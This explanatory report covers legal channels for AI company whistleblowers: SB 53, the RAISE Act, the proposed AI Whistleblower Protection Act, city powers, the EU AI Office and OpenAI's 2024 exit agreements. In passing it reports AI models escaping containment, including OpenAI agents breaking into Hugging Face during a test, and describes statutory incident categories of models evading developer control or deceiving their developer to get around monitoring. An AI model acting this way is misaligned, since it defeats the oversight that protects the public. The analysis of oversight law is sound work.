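# Whistleblower channels for AI company employees: state attorneys general, city governments and referrals between them

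## What a whistleblower channel is and which governments can act on a report

A whistleblower is someone who reports danger or wrongdoing at an organisation where they work or used to work. A whistleblower channel consists of the law that protects the whistleblower, the office that receives the report and the authority that can act on it.

The United States has no single whistleblower channel for people who work at AI companies. Some federal statutes cover particular industries, each state has its own employment law, and since 2025 two states have added laws on frontier developers, which are companies that train AI models above a computing threshold set by law. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York City has also had bills in 2026, although a city has far less power over these companies than a state.

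### Why insiders matter

Outsiders can test a chatbot that a company sells, but they need the company's permission to watch the training run that produced it, read internal test results or try models reserved for staff. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a product on the market generates user complaints, outside research and press coverage whether or not its maker cooperates, while a model used only inside the company generates none of these. An internal model may also be riskier, since staff often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may give these versions access to the company's code and servers. California's and New York's new laws call for summaries of the risks from internal use, but on Kwon and Casper's reading, neither gives the state an independent way to check them. Nuclear plants, by comparison, have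 federal inspectors on site with live monitoring data.

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, reportedly had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult to contain in internal tests. This account comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates inside the two companies. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", but readers have no way to find out how dangerous the models are. Specialists have trouble too. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that the capabilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially hard to assess, as may the damage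 thieves could do with a stolen copy.

Voluntary disclosure does not make up the difference. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on what they publish. The average was 41 out of 100, down 17 points in a year, though stricter criteria for several indicators may explain some of the drop. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the paper behind the index, found that companies were most secretive about their training data and the computing power they use for training.

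Companies can also be slow to report what goes wrong. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. The piece is a commentary by Koch with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, and all three argue for stronger outside checks.

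Employees are the obvious remaining source of information. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones who know enough to spot its risks. The two authors expect tips to stay useful even if governments acquire better tools. They cite the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, which knows its industry well but has still paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012.

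### Protection, intake and power to act

Whistleblower protection is a rule against retaliation, such as firing, demotion, pay cuts, legal threats or other punishment for making a report. Its scope depends on who reports, to whom and about what. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats these as the main choices in designing such a law. For example, New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of its Labor Law, covers employees, former employees and individual contractors who go to a supervisor or a "public body" (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*). Before going to a public body, they must normally try in good faith to alert a supervisor and give the employer a chance to fix the problem. They can skip that step if, for instance, the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe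 the employer would destroy evidence.

Finding problems is the job of safety staff at AI companies, so an employer may argue that a warning from them was ordinary work, not whistleblowing. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) urges lawmakers to rule out that argument. New York and California already have in their general whistleblower statutes, which apply whether or not the disclosure is part of the employee's duties.

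Even good legal protection mostly helps after the employer has retaliated, through a lawsuit. An employee in New York has two years to sue for reinstatement and lost pay, but the employer has a defence if it acted on other grounds, which can be hard to disprove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said the reason was that she had sexually discriminated against a male employee. She denies doing so, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

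Intake is the forms, hotlines, portals and staff through which an office receives and sorts reports. In September 2026, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to use a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to the local news report *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). A good intake office also has to understand the reports it receives. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research group LawAI, recommends a hotline or a designated government office, partly because such an office could handle trade secrets securely and because reports would reach the people best equipped to judge them.

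Power to act means the authority to demand documents, sue, or order a change. Using that authority depends on information. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need to know what is happening inside a company before they can use the powers that would let them find out. A federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators request code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would already have to know which company to investigate, which they could learn from a tip.

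A channel fails if any of these parts is missing. Without protection, knowledgeable people keep quiet or take a large personal risk. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026 and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. All three dispute this, and one of them, Mikita Balesni, says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. California's general statute covers reports to government and law enforcement agencies, superiors, colleagues with authority to investigate, and public bodies holding an inquiry. It does not list outside safety organisations, so an employee who reports to one may have no claim under it.

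If an office lacks competent intake, it may handle a whistleblower's report in the same queue as complaints about refunds. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that whistleblowers often had to overcome doubts that anyone would act on their reports. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Employers retaliated in 57 to 67 per cent of them. Half of the first reports went outside the organisation, compared with more than 80 per cent of the last reports, which suggests that outside offices often hear from people who have already reported internally without success. The sample consists of well-known cases in which the whistleblower eventually succeeded, so the percentages are a poor guide to whistleblowers in general.

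An office without power to act on a report can only sympathise or pass it on. Even having that power does not guarantee results. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, and Microsoft's board that the company's image generator was producing violent content alongside images of children. According to *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025), Microsoft allegedly went on marketing the product without significant changes.

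The three parts can be in different offices. *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, the model workplace notice from the California Labor Commissioner's Office, explains who is protected, gives the attorney general's hotline number, and states that the attorney general will refer callers to the appropriate authority. In a referral, the body that received a report passes it to one with the power to act on it.

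### Illegal conduct and dangerous conduct

Whistleblower law developed largely to protect reports of lawbreaking. California's general statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is typical. It requires the employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024). The workplace notice also covers unsafe conditions for the employees themselves, so an engineer who reports bad wiring in the server room is protected without having to name a broken law, but one who reports a dangerous model may not be.

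Suppose an employee works at an AI company too small to be covered by the new frontier AI laws. While testing a model before release, she finds that a persistent user can get it to explain how to disable the alarms at a water-treatment plant. The company's safety policy calls for a delay, but her managers release the model on schedule and say nothing publicly about the tests. No statute forbids this. She wants to report it to the state attorney general.

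In California her position is weak because the company broke its own policy rather than a law, a problem that Bommasani and colleagues raise in general terms. She might rely on court-made rules against firings that violate public policy, but LawAI warns that even a lawyer often cannot predict whether those rules will apply. New York's Section 740 protects her better because it also covers an employee who reasonably believes that a practice "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Even if she is protected, however, the attorney general who receives her report may have no law to enforce.

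Trade secret law makes the engineer's position worse. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer's test results could well count as trade secrets, and she suspects no violation. Her case would be somewhat stronger if the company had lied publicly about its tests, since that might be unlawful. Bullock and Arnold discuss a similar case in which the company did lie publicly, and they still call the illegality "highly uncertain".

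In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies described the problem in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated".

New AI laws can close the gap by protecting reports of danger directly, as SB 53 does for catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly in terms of mass casualties or very large property damage. They can also impose safety duties, so that ignoring a danger becomes a violation. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a company that fails to meet its SB 53 duties breaks California law, so any employee who reports the failure has the older protection for reports of lawbreaking. Neither route helps the engineer in the example, whose employer is too small.

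LawAI argues against protecting every disclosure, because an overly broad law would let companies obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff and could shield someone who published details of a dangerous capability that others might copy. It prefers to protect good-faith reports of "substantial and specific" dangers and, if trade secrets are a concern, only those made to a secure government office. Bullock and Arnold accept that a similar standard in a pending federal bill would probably leave reports of highly speculative fears unprotected. This gap may matter more in AI than in other fields, because some of the harms people fear have no precedent that would make them look specific.

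### Federal, state and city governments

Federal agencies act within the fields that Congress assigns them. The FTC pursues deceptive business practices and the SEC protects investors, and either might take up an AI safety report that fits its field. Congress has given neither agency general authority over frontier AI. Federal protection for whistleblowers is also patchy. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, notes that AI workers lack the clear statutory protections that nuclear energy and aviation workers have.

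The most promising recipient is usually the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who can investigate and sue companies on the public's behalf. States have laws against deceptive business practices, and the attorney general is typically a main enforcer. Attorneys general can generally demand documents before they sue, which is how an employee's account becomes evidence. They can then ask a court for penalties or an order that the company change its conduct. To act on a report, they still need a law that the company may have broken.

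Cities divide their work among several bodies, and the names vary:

- The city council passes local laws, approves the budget and holds hearings. Some councils can compel witnesses to attend.
- The city attorney is the city's own lawyer. Some states also let certain city attorneys sue companies under state consumer law.
- A consumer agency, where a city has one, enforces local rules on matters such as deceptive sales practices, and often licenses businesses.
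- An inspector general investigates fraud and misconduct in the city's government and among its contractors, so an AI company would normally come within reach only by doing business with the city.

A city has only the powers its state allows. Home rule is the power a state grants its cities to make their own laws on local matters. California and New York both grant it in their constitutions, provided that local laws do not conflict with the state's general laws. Home rule comfortably covers a rule on how a city's own departments use AI, but a rule on how a company trains a model for customers around the world is much harder to call local.

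Under pre-emption, a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law on the same matter. A legislature can write this into a statute, or a court can infer it because the two laws conflict or because the higher government has taken over the whole subject. Either the state or Congress can displace a city's law. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 against a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, as Cortese and colleagues recount. That December President Trump signed an executive order that aims to block state AI laws. An executive order cannot normally displace a state statute without an act of Congress, and in *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), the whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg expected California to challenge this one. A coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. in December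 2025 opposed any federal pre-emption of state or local AI laws on the ground that it would endanger whistleblowers.

A city can generally hear a concern about an AI company even if its power to regulate the company is limited. A council member can meet an employee, and a committee can hold a hearing, without any authority to fine the company. State employment law may protect the employee who speaks to them. New York's definition of a public body includes "any elected local governmental body" and its members and employees, so the engineer who tells a council member's aide about the water-plant tests can have the same protection as if she had gone to the attorney general. California's statute refers to government agencies without limiting them to state or federal ones. But the aide cannot make the company withdraw the model. That takes an office with a law to enforce, so the aide can probably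 help most by getting the report there quickly without exposing the engineer's name.

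## The OpenAI exit agreements of 2024, and the federal, European and company channels

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign contracts not to criticise the company. Someone who has signed such a contract might never contact an attorney general or a council member. The dispute over these contracts influenced the main proposal for a federal AI whistleblower law and shows how little existing federal law covers.

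### The exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting in OpenAI's governance and safety teams, announced in April 2024 that he had resigned. On 11 May he wrote in an online comment that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise a company. His refusal put at risk shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Press estimates valued the shares at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history by AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers.

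The news site Vox published the terms on 17 May. Employees who signed could never criticise OpenAI, do anything that might harm its finances or reputation, or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing vested equity (shares they had already earned). OpenAI appears to have used such terms since 2017, and the secrecy clause helps explain why they stayed hidden for seven years.

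OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the next day that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He also apologised and said he had not known about the clause that let OpenAI take shares back. Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved it. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit agreement and promised to release former employees from them, except where the company had made the same promise in return. More than 500 people may have signed the agreement. Only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them, though others may have seen no reason to announce it.

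Anthropic had used similar terms in its severance agreements. One of its co-founders wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since June and would not enforce the old ones. Both companies acted voluntarily. The legal publication Lawfare pointed out that OpenAI's promises did not stop other developers from proposing equally broad contracts.

Kokotajlo was still not free to tell everything he knew, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI remained in force. A confidentiality or nondisclosure agreement (NDA) restricts information, which a regulator needs more than the criticism that a non-disparagement agreement restricts. The open letter that he and 12 others published in June 2024 therefore asked companies to set up anonymous reporting processes and not to retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks, as well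 as to end non-disparagement terms.

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC alleging that the company's NDAs violated federal whistleblower law by stopping employees from warning regulators. Five US senators wrote to Altman that month, asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any terms that could penalise employees for raising concerns. Senator Chuck Grassley followed in August with questions about possible SEC investigations and how many employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities. There is no public record of whether the SEC acted on the complaint. The lack of a record is weak evidence either way, because the SEC normally keeps investigations confidential and can close one without an announcement.

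### What federal securities law protects

SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the SEC about a possible securities violation. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, explains that enforcing a confidentiality agreement to impede such a report, or threatening to enforce one, breaks the rule. The rule suited the OpenAI complaint well because the whistleblowers had to show only that the company's contracts obstructed reports to the SEC, not that a model was dangerous or that OpenAI had defrauded investors.

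The rule does not get anyone their job back. For that, an employee needs a statute against retaliation, and federal securities law has two.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or violations of SEC rules. The Labor Department at first read the law narrowly and dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court held that it also covers employees of a public company's contractors (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2026). An engineer at Google or Meta can use it, but one at a privately owned AI company will usually struggle to do so.

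The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the SEC's reward programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money the SEC collects if the penalties exceed $1 million. The Act also lets whistleblowers who suffer retaliation sue for double back pay. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court limited that right to people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who tells only her manager cannot sue for retaliation under Dodd-Frank.

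These incentives have weakened. The SEC paid whistleblowers only $60 million in the 2025 financial year, a steep fall, and Debevoise found in March 2026 that the agency was also enforcing Rule 21F-17 less actively. The SEC set up a unit in February 2025 to target fraud involving AI and other new technologies, but the agency had brought only one AI-related fraud case under its current leadership by then. The Justice Department has its own pilot programme, which pays for information about corporate crime that the department did not already have.

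All of this depends on financial or criminal wrongdoing. The engineer in the previous section worked for a company that released a model that could explain how to disable a water plant's alarms. If the company had told investors that it never releases a model that fails a safety test, she could report a misleading statement to the SEC. If it had told investors nothing about its tests, she would know of no securities violation to report. A criminal provision of Sarbanes-Oxley punishes retaliation with up to ten years in prison, but it would not help her either, because it protects only people who give law enforcement officers truthful information about a federal offence.

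Sayidali and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, in which an OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test. If an employee had foreseen the escape and warned a government agency, it is unclear whether the law would have protected them. Another federal statute, the Whistleblower Protection Act, covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees.

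### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792) on 15 May 2025 with three Democratic and two Republican colleagues. The bill would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to private AI work. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that Congress has often passed whistleblower laws for single industries, including nuclear energy in 1978 and later the airlines.

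The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no computing threshold, so it would reach the engineer's small company. She would need a reasonable belief that she was reporting one of these:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology
- a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

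The clause on dangers would help her most. According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not read "substantial and specific" as requiring a catastrophe, so the bill's protection is much broader than SB 53's, which covers reports of catastrophic risk.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they describe as unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They fear that a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. For example, the engineer's managers might cite small print telling users not to attack water plants. The objection is a good one, but it may overstate what she would have to prove, because the bill protects her if she reasonably believes the response was inadequate,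 even if a court later disagrees.

Under the bill, a whistleblower could report to the US attorney general, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, she could report to a supervisor, or to a colleague she reasonably believes can investigate or stop the misconduct. The bill also protects people who testify or assist in official investigations.

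A state attorney general's office might qualify as a "law enforcement agency", since the bill does not limit that phrase to federal bodies. Gitau and colleagues would have the bill name state attorneys general and regulators explicitly and protect reports that a company has broken a state AI law. Under the current text, a researcher who reports her employer to California for violating SB 53 would have no federal protection unless the facts also showed a danger, a security lapse or a federal violation. The bill does not list city councils as recipients of protected reports.

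The bill also does not cover disclosures to journalists or the public. Kokotajlo had refused to sign the exit agreement because he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, and the bill would not have protected him when he did so online.

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, under rules borrowed from the airline whistleblower law. She would have to show that her report was a contributing factor in the retaliation, which is much easier than proving it was the main reason. The employer could then escape liability only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury.

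The bill bars lawsuits filed more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the worker knew or should have known the key facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. But the airline law allows only 90 days for the initial complaint to the Labor Department, so a worker who spent four months looking for a lawyer could lose her claim before the longer limits expired.

Under the bill, a successful whistleblower would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. The bill does not mention equity, and Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on unvested shares as unsettled. Those shares could be worth more than the salary. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. The bill also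 sets no fine for companies that retaliate and offers no specific help to foreign employees who could lose their visas along with their jobs.

**Waivers and arbitration.** Under the bill, no contract or company policy could remove these rights. An employer could not force a worker into arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case, before she sought relief. Had the bill been law, OpenAI could not have used an exit agreement to stop a former employee from reporting a danger to Congress. But the bill would not prohibit companies from writing intimidating agreements, and an employee who believes such an agreement is binding may never consult a lawyer. Gitau and colleagues suggest adding a ban modelled on Rule 21F-17.

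They would also protect outside evaluators. AI companies often let independent organisations test a model before release. A researcher at such an organisation might discover that the developer had published only the flattering results. Because she is neither the developer's employee nor its contractor, the bill may not protect her if the developer retaliates.

### Pending bills and state law

Congress had not passed S.1792 by August 2026. As of June 2026, Legisletter's bill-tracking page *S. 1792* listed no action beyond the bill's referral to the Senate's health and labour committee on the day it was introduced. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support of the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried a faster route by proposing nearly identical protections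 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in July over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026).

Other federal proposals could both add and remove protections for AI employees. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would bar AI companies from retaliating against employees who report violations of federal AI laws. It would also suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

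The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presents the draft as raising the leading state protections to a national standard. The draft's whistleblower rules would indeed apply to the whole industry, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the laws of California and Illinois go further by also requiring frontier developers to tell certain employees about their rights and to give them a way to report anonymously inside the company. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful on balance as written because of its effect on state laws.

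General employment statutes, such as New York's section 740, would probably survive, because the draft exempts laws of general applicability. It is less clear whether SB 53's whistleblower section would. Even if it did, employees would have less to report once the state could no longer enforce SB 53's safety duties. Transparency International U.S. and its allies supported S.1792 but gave this as a reason not to accept pre-emption in exchange for it.

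Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of their draft on 23 July 2026 as the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill on audits and transparency reports, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. They left out the whistleblower protections. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that an employee could send a confidential incident report to the Commerce Department, as any member of the public could, but would have no new protection from being fired for it. As introduced, the bill would displace state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, including those in SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. Trahan has since revised the bill, so its effect on state law may have changed.

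### The European channel

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In November 2025, the Commission launched an online tool for reporting suspected breaches to the office. The tool is meant for people with a professional connection to a company that provides such models. The Commission says they can remain anonymous, write in any official EU language, and use an encrypted inbox to answer questions and receive updates. The inbox is valuable because an investigator who cannot ask an anonymous source a follow-up question may have to drop the case.

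The EU Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws that they learned about through work. It covers contractors, shareholders, trainees and job applicants as well as employees. Authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch favour such deadlines because they think the main deterrent to whistleblowing is the expectation that nothing will happen. However, the Directive sets these deadlines for national authorities, and they may not apply to reports sent to the AI Office.

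On 2 August 2026, the Directive began to cover breaches of the AI Act. Until then, a whistleblower had to show that the breach also fell under another area of EU law, such as product safety or data protection. On the same day, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

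The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee who reports an ignored danger may well be reporting a breach. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists the main risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The rules generally apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

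American employees benefit less. According to METR, the Directive's protection is enforceable for employees whose contracts fall under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco with a California contract can send the AI Office a report, but she would probably have to rely on American law if her employer fired her.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Signatories promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks, and to tell staff every year about their whistleblower policy. Meta declined to sign and must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

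The Directive can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. American advocates disagree about whether to copy this. Gitau and three colleagues, including Ganz and Koch, would add a similar provision to S.1792. In their general guide, however, Ganz and Koch advise against such a provision because it would be unprecedented in the United States.

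### Company policies

Most employees can raise a concern inside the company first, and SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous way to do so. Outsiders know little about how well these systems work. AIWI found that, as of January 2026, OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. The scores below come from the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. They measure whether a company has stated publicly that NDAs and non-disparagement terms cannot block safety whistleblowing.

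| Company | Full policy public by January 2026 | Index score out of 10 | Signed the EU safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 7 | Yes |
| Anthropic | No, but it had shared details and promised to publish | 10 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | No | 7 | Yes, through Google |
| Meta | No | 0 | No |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | No | 0 | Yes |

A zero means the company had disclosed no such limit on its agreements. Its internal rules could be better, but a new employee cannot check them before signing a contract.

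Since about April 2024, OpenAI has run a 24-hour hotline that accepts anonymous concerns. It published its Raising Concerns Policy that October and expanded it in January 2026. The policy prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies such as the SEC, which addresses part of the 2024 complaint.

AIWI still sees serious weaknesses. The promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding, in which case an employee could not sue if the company broke it. The policy also does not clearly separate the people who handle reports from executives, the legal department and human resources. Ganz and Koch recommend that a company's board oversee the channel and that whistleblowers receive monthly updates and be able to report directly to the board.

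AIWI's remaining criticism is that OpenAI has not ruled out using attorney-client privilege to withhold the records of an internal investigation. This privilege keeps communications between a client and its lawyers out of court. Companies have good reasons to involve lawyers, and Debevoise recommends doing so when a complaint alleges illegal conduct, partly because outside counsel can strengthen a claim of privilege. A careful internal report may therefore lead to an investigation whose findings neither the employee nor a state attorney general can obtain. The employee would be wise to get her own legal advice before she reports, and to keep a dated record of what she reported and to whom, without copying confidential files.

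## California's SB 53: who is protected, for what, and when they tell whom

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and its whistleblower rules took effect in January 2026 as sections 1107 to 1107.2 of California's Labor Code. They protect safety staff at a handful of AI companies who report a catastrophic danger, even if nobody has broken a law. Section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower statute, protects other employees at those companies only when they report lawbreaking, but they can report it to almost any part of government, probably including a city.

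### Which companies and which dangers

The rules in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, apply to frontier developers. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) with more than 10^26 computing operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

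In January 2026 LawAI knew of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as large. The list has probably grown since, but companies seldom publish how much computing power they use, so an employee may know before the state does that her employer has crossed the threshold.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a foundation model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size in a single incident. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The risk must come from the way the frontier developer develops, stores, uses or deploys the model, and the incident must involve the model doing at least one of these things:

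- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

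The definition used for SB 53's safety duties for companies is nearly identical but covers only frontier models. The Labor Code's definition covers foundation models, so an employee of a frontier developer can also report a danger from one of its smaller general-purpose models.

The list of things the model must do may exclude more warnings than the casualty figure does. If the water-plant engineer from the earlier example worked for a large frontier developer, her warning probably would not count as a report of catastrophic risk, even though thousands of people might be at risk. A human would be directing the attack, the model would not have escaped anyone's control, and a sabotaged water plant would be hard to classify as a chemical weapon. LawAI likewise concludes that the definition does not cover a cyberattack that a person tells a model to carry out, however large.

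CEB's guide for lawyers, *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA*, gives the example of an engineer who notices that an AI system running a regional power grid could overload transformers and cause more than $1 billion in damage. The guide says SB 53 protects her if she reports this internally. That is doubtful, because an ordinary malfunction does not involve a weapon, a crime or an escape from control. To be protected, she would also have to work for the model's developer, not the electricity company.

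### Who counts as a covered employee

Published summaries differ on who has these rights. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's alert *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) states that employers must notify "all employees", and CEB describes protections for employees in general. Bloomberg Government's *AI Safety Disclosure Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2025) still included contractors eight days after an amendment had removed them.

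The statute is narrower, because its ban on retaliation, its notices and its internal channel apply only to a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Section 1107.1 preserves the right of other employees to report violations under section 1102.5. All employees are therefore protected when they report that a developer broke SB 53, but only covered employees are protected when they report a danger that involves no violation of law.

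The Labor Code lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death, injury or property loss
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

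It is unclear how many people count as "responsible" for these risks. LawAI says a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, since stolen weights can cause financial loss. A narrow reading could cover only the few members of a safety team who handle catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the definition probably covers most staff whose work relates to AI safety, but a court may have to decide. Even a broad reading would probably exclude a salesperson who finds an alarming test result in a shared folder.

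The definition does not mention former employees. A researcher who resigns and goes to the attorney general a month later might have to argue that the law still protected her, and the company could retaliate even after she left, for example by cancelling her shares.

Covered employees can report a danger from a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. The incident list has also caused confusion on this point because three of its four incidents require actual harm, but the Labor Code uses the list only to identify covered employees. In December 2025 the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, compared SB 53 with other whistleblower laws and classed it as giving no protection before harm occurs, although the article acknowledged an exception for predicted catastrophes.

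### What a covered employee can report, and to whom

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things. Either the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk, or the developer has violated its safety duties under SB 53. She has protection if she tells:

- the attorney general, including through the state's whistleblower hotline
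- a federal authority
- a person with authority over her
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

The water-plant engineer might be able to report a violation of SB 53, which requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. If the framework contained the promise to delay the release, her managers broke state law by ignoring it, and she can report that. If the promise was only in another company policy, she probably cannot.

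Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, found it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the US attorney general. It almost certainly means California's, because the section refers to the state hotline and the US attorney general would already count as a federal authority. Luskin and LawAI both doubt whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, which the statute does not settle.

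The list of recipients does not include journalists, cities or the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, although SB 53 makes companies send that office their reports of critical safety incidents. The attorney general may forward a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but the provision does not mention cities.

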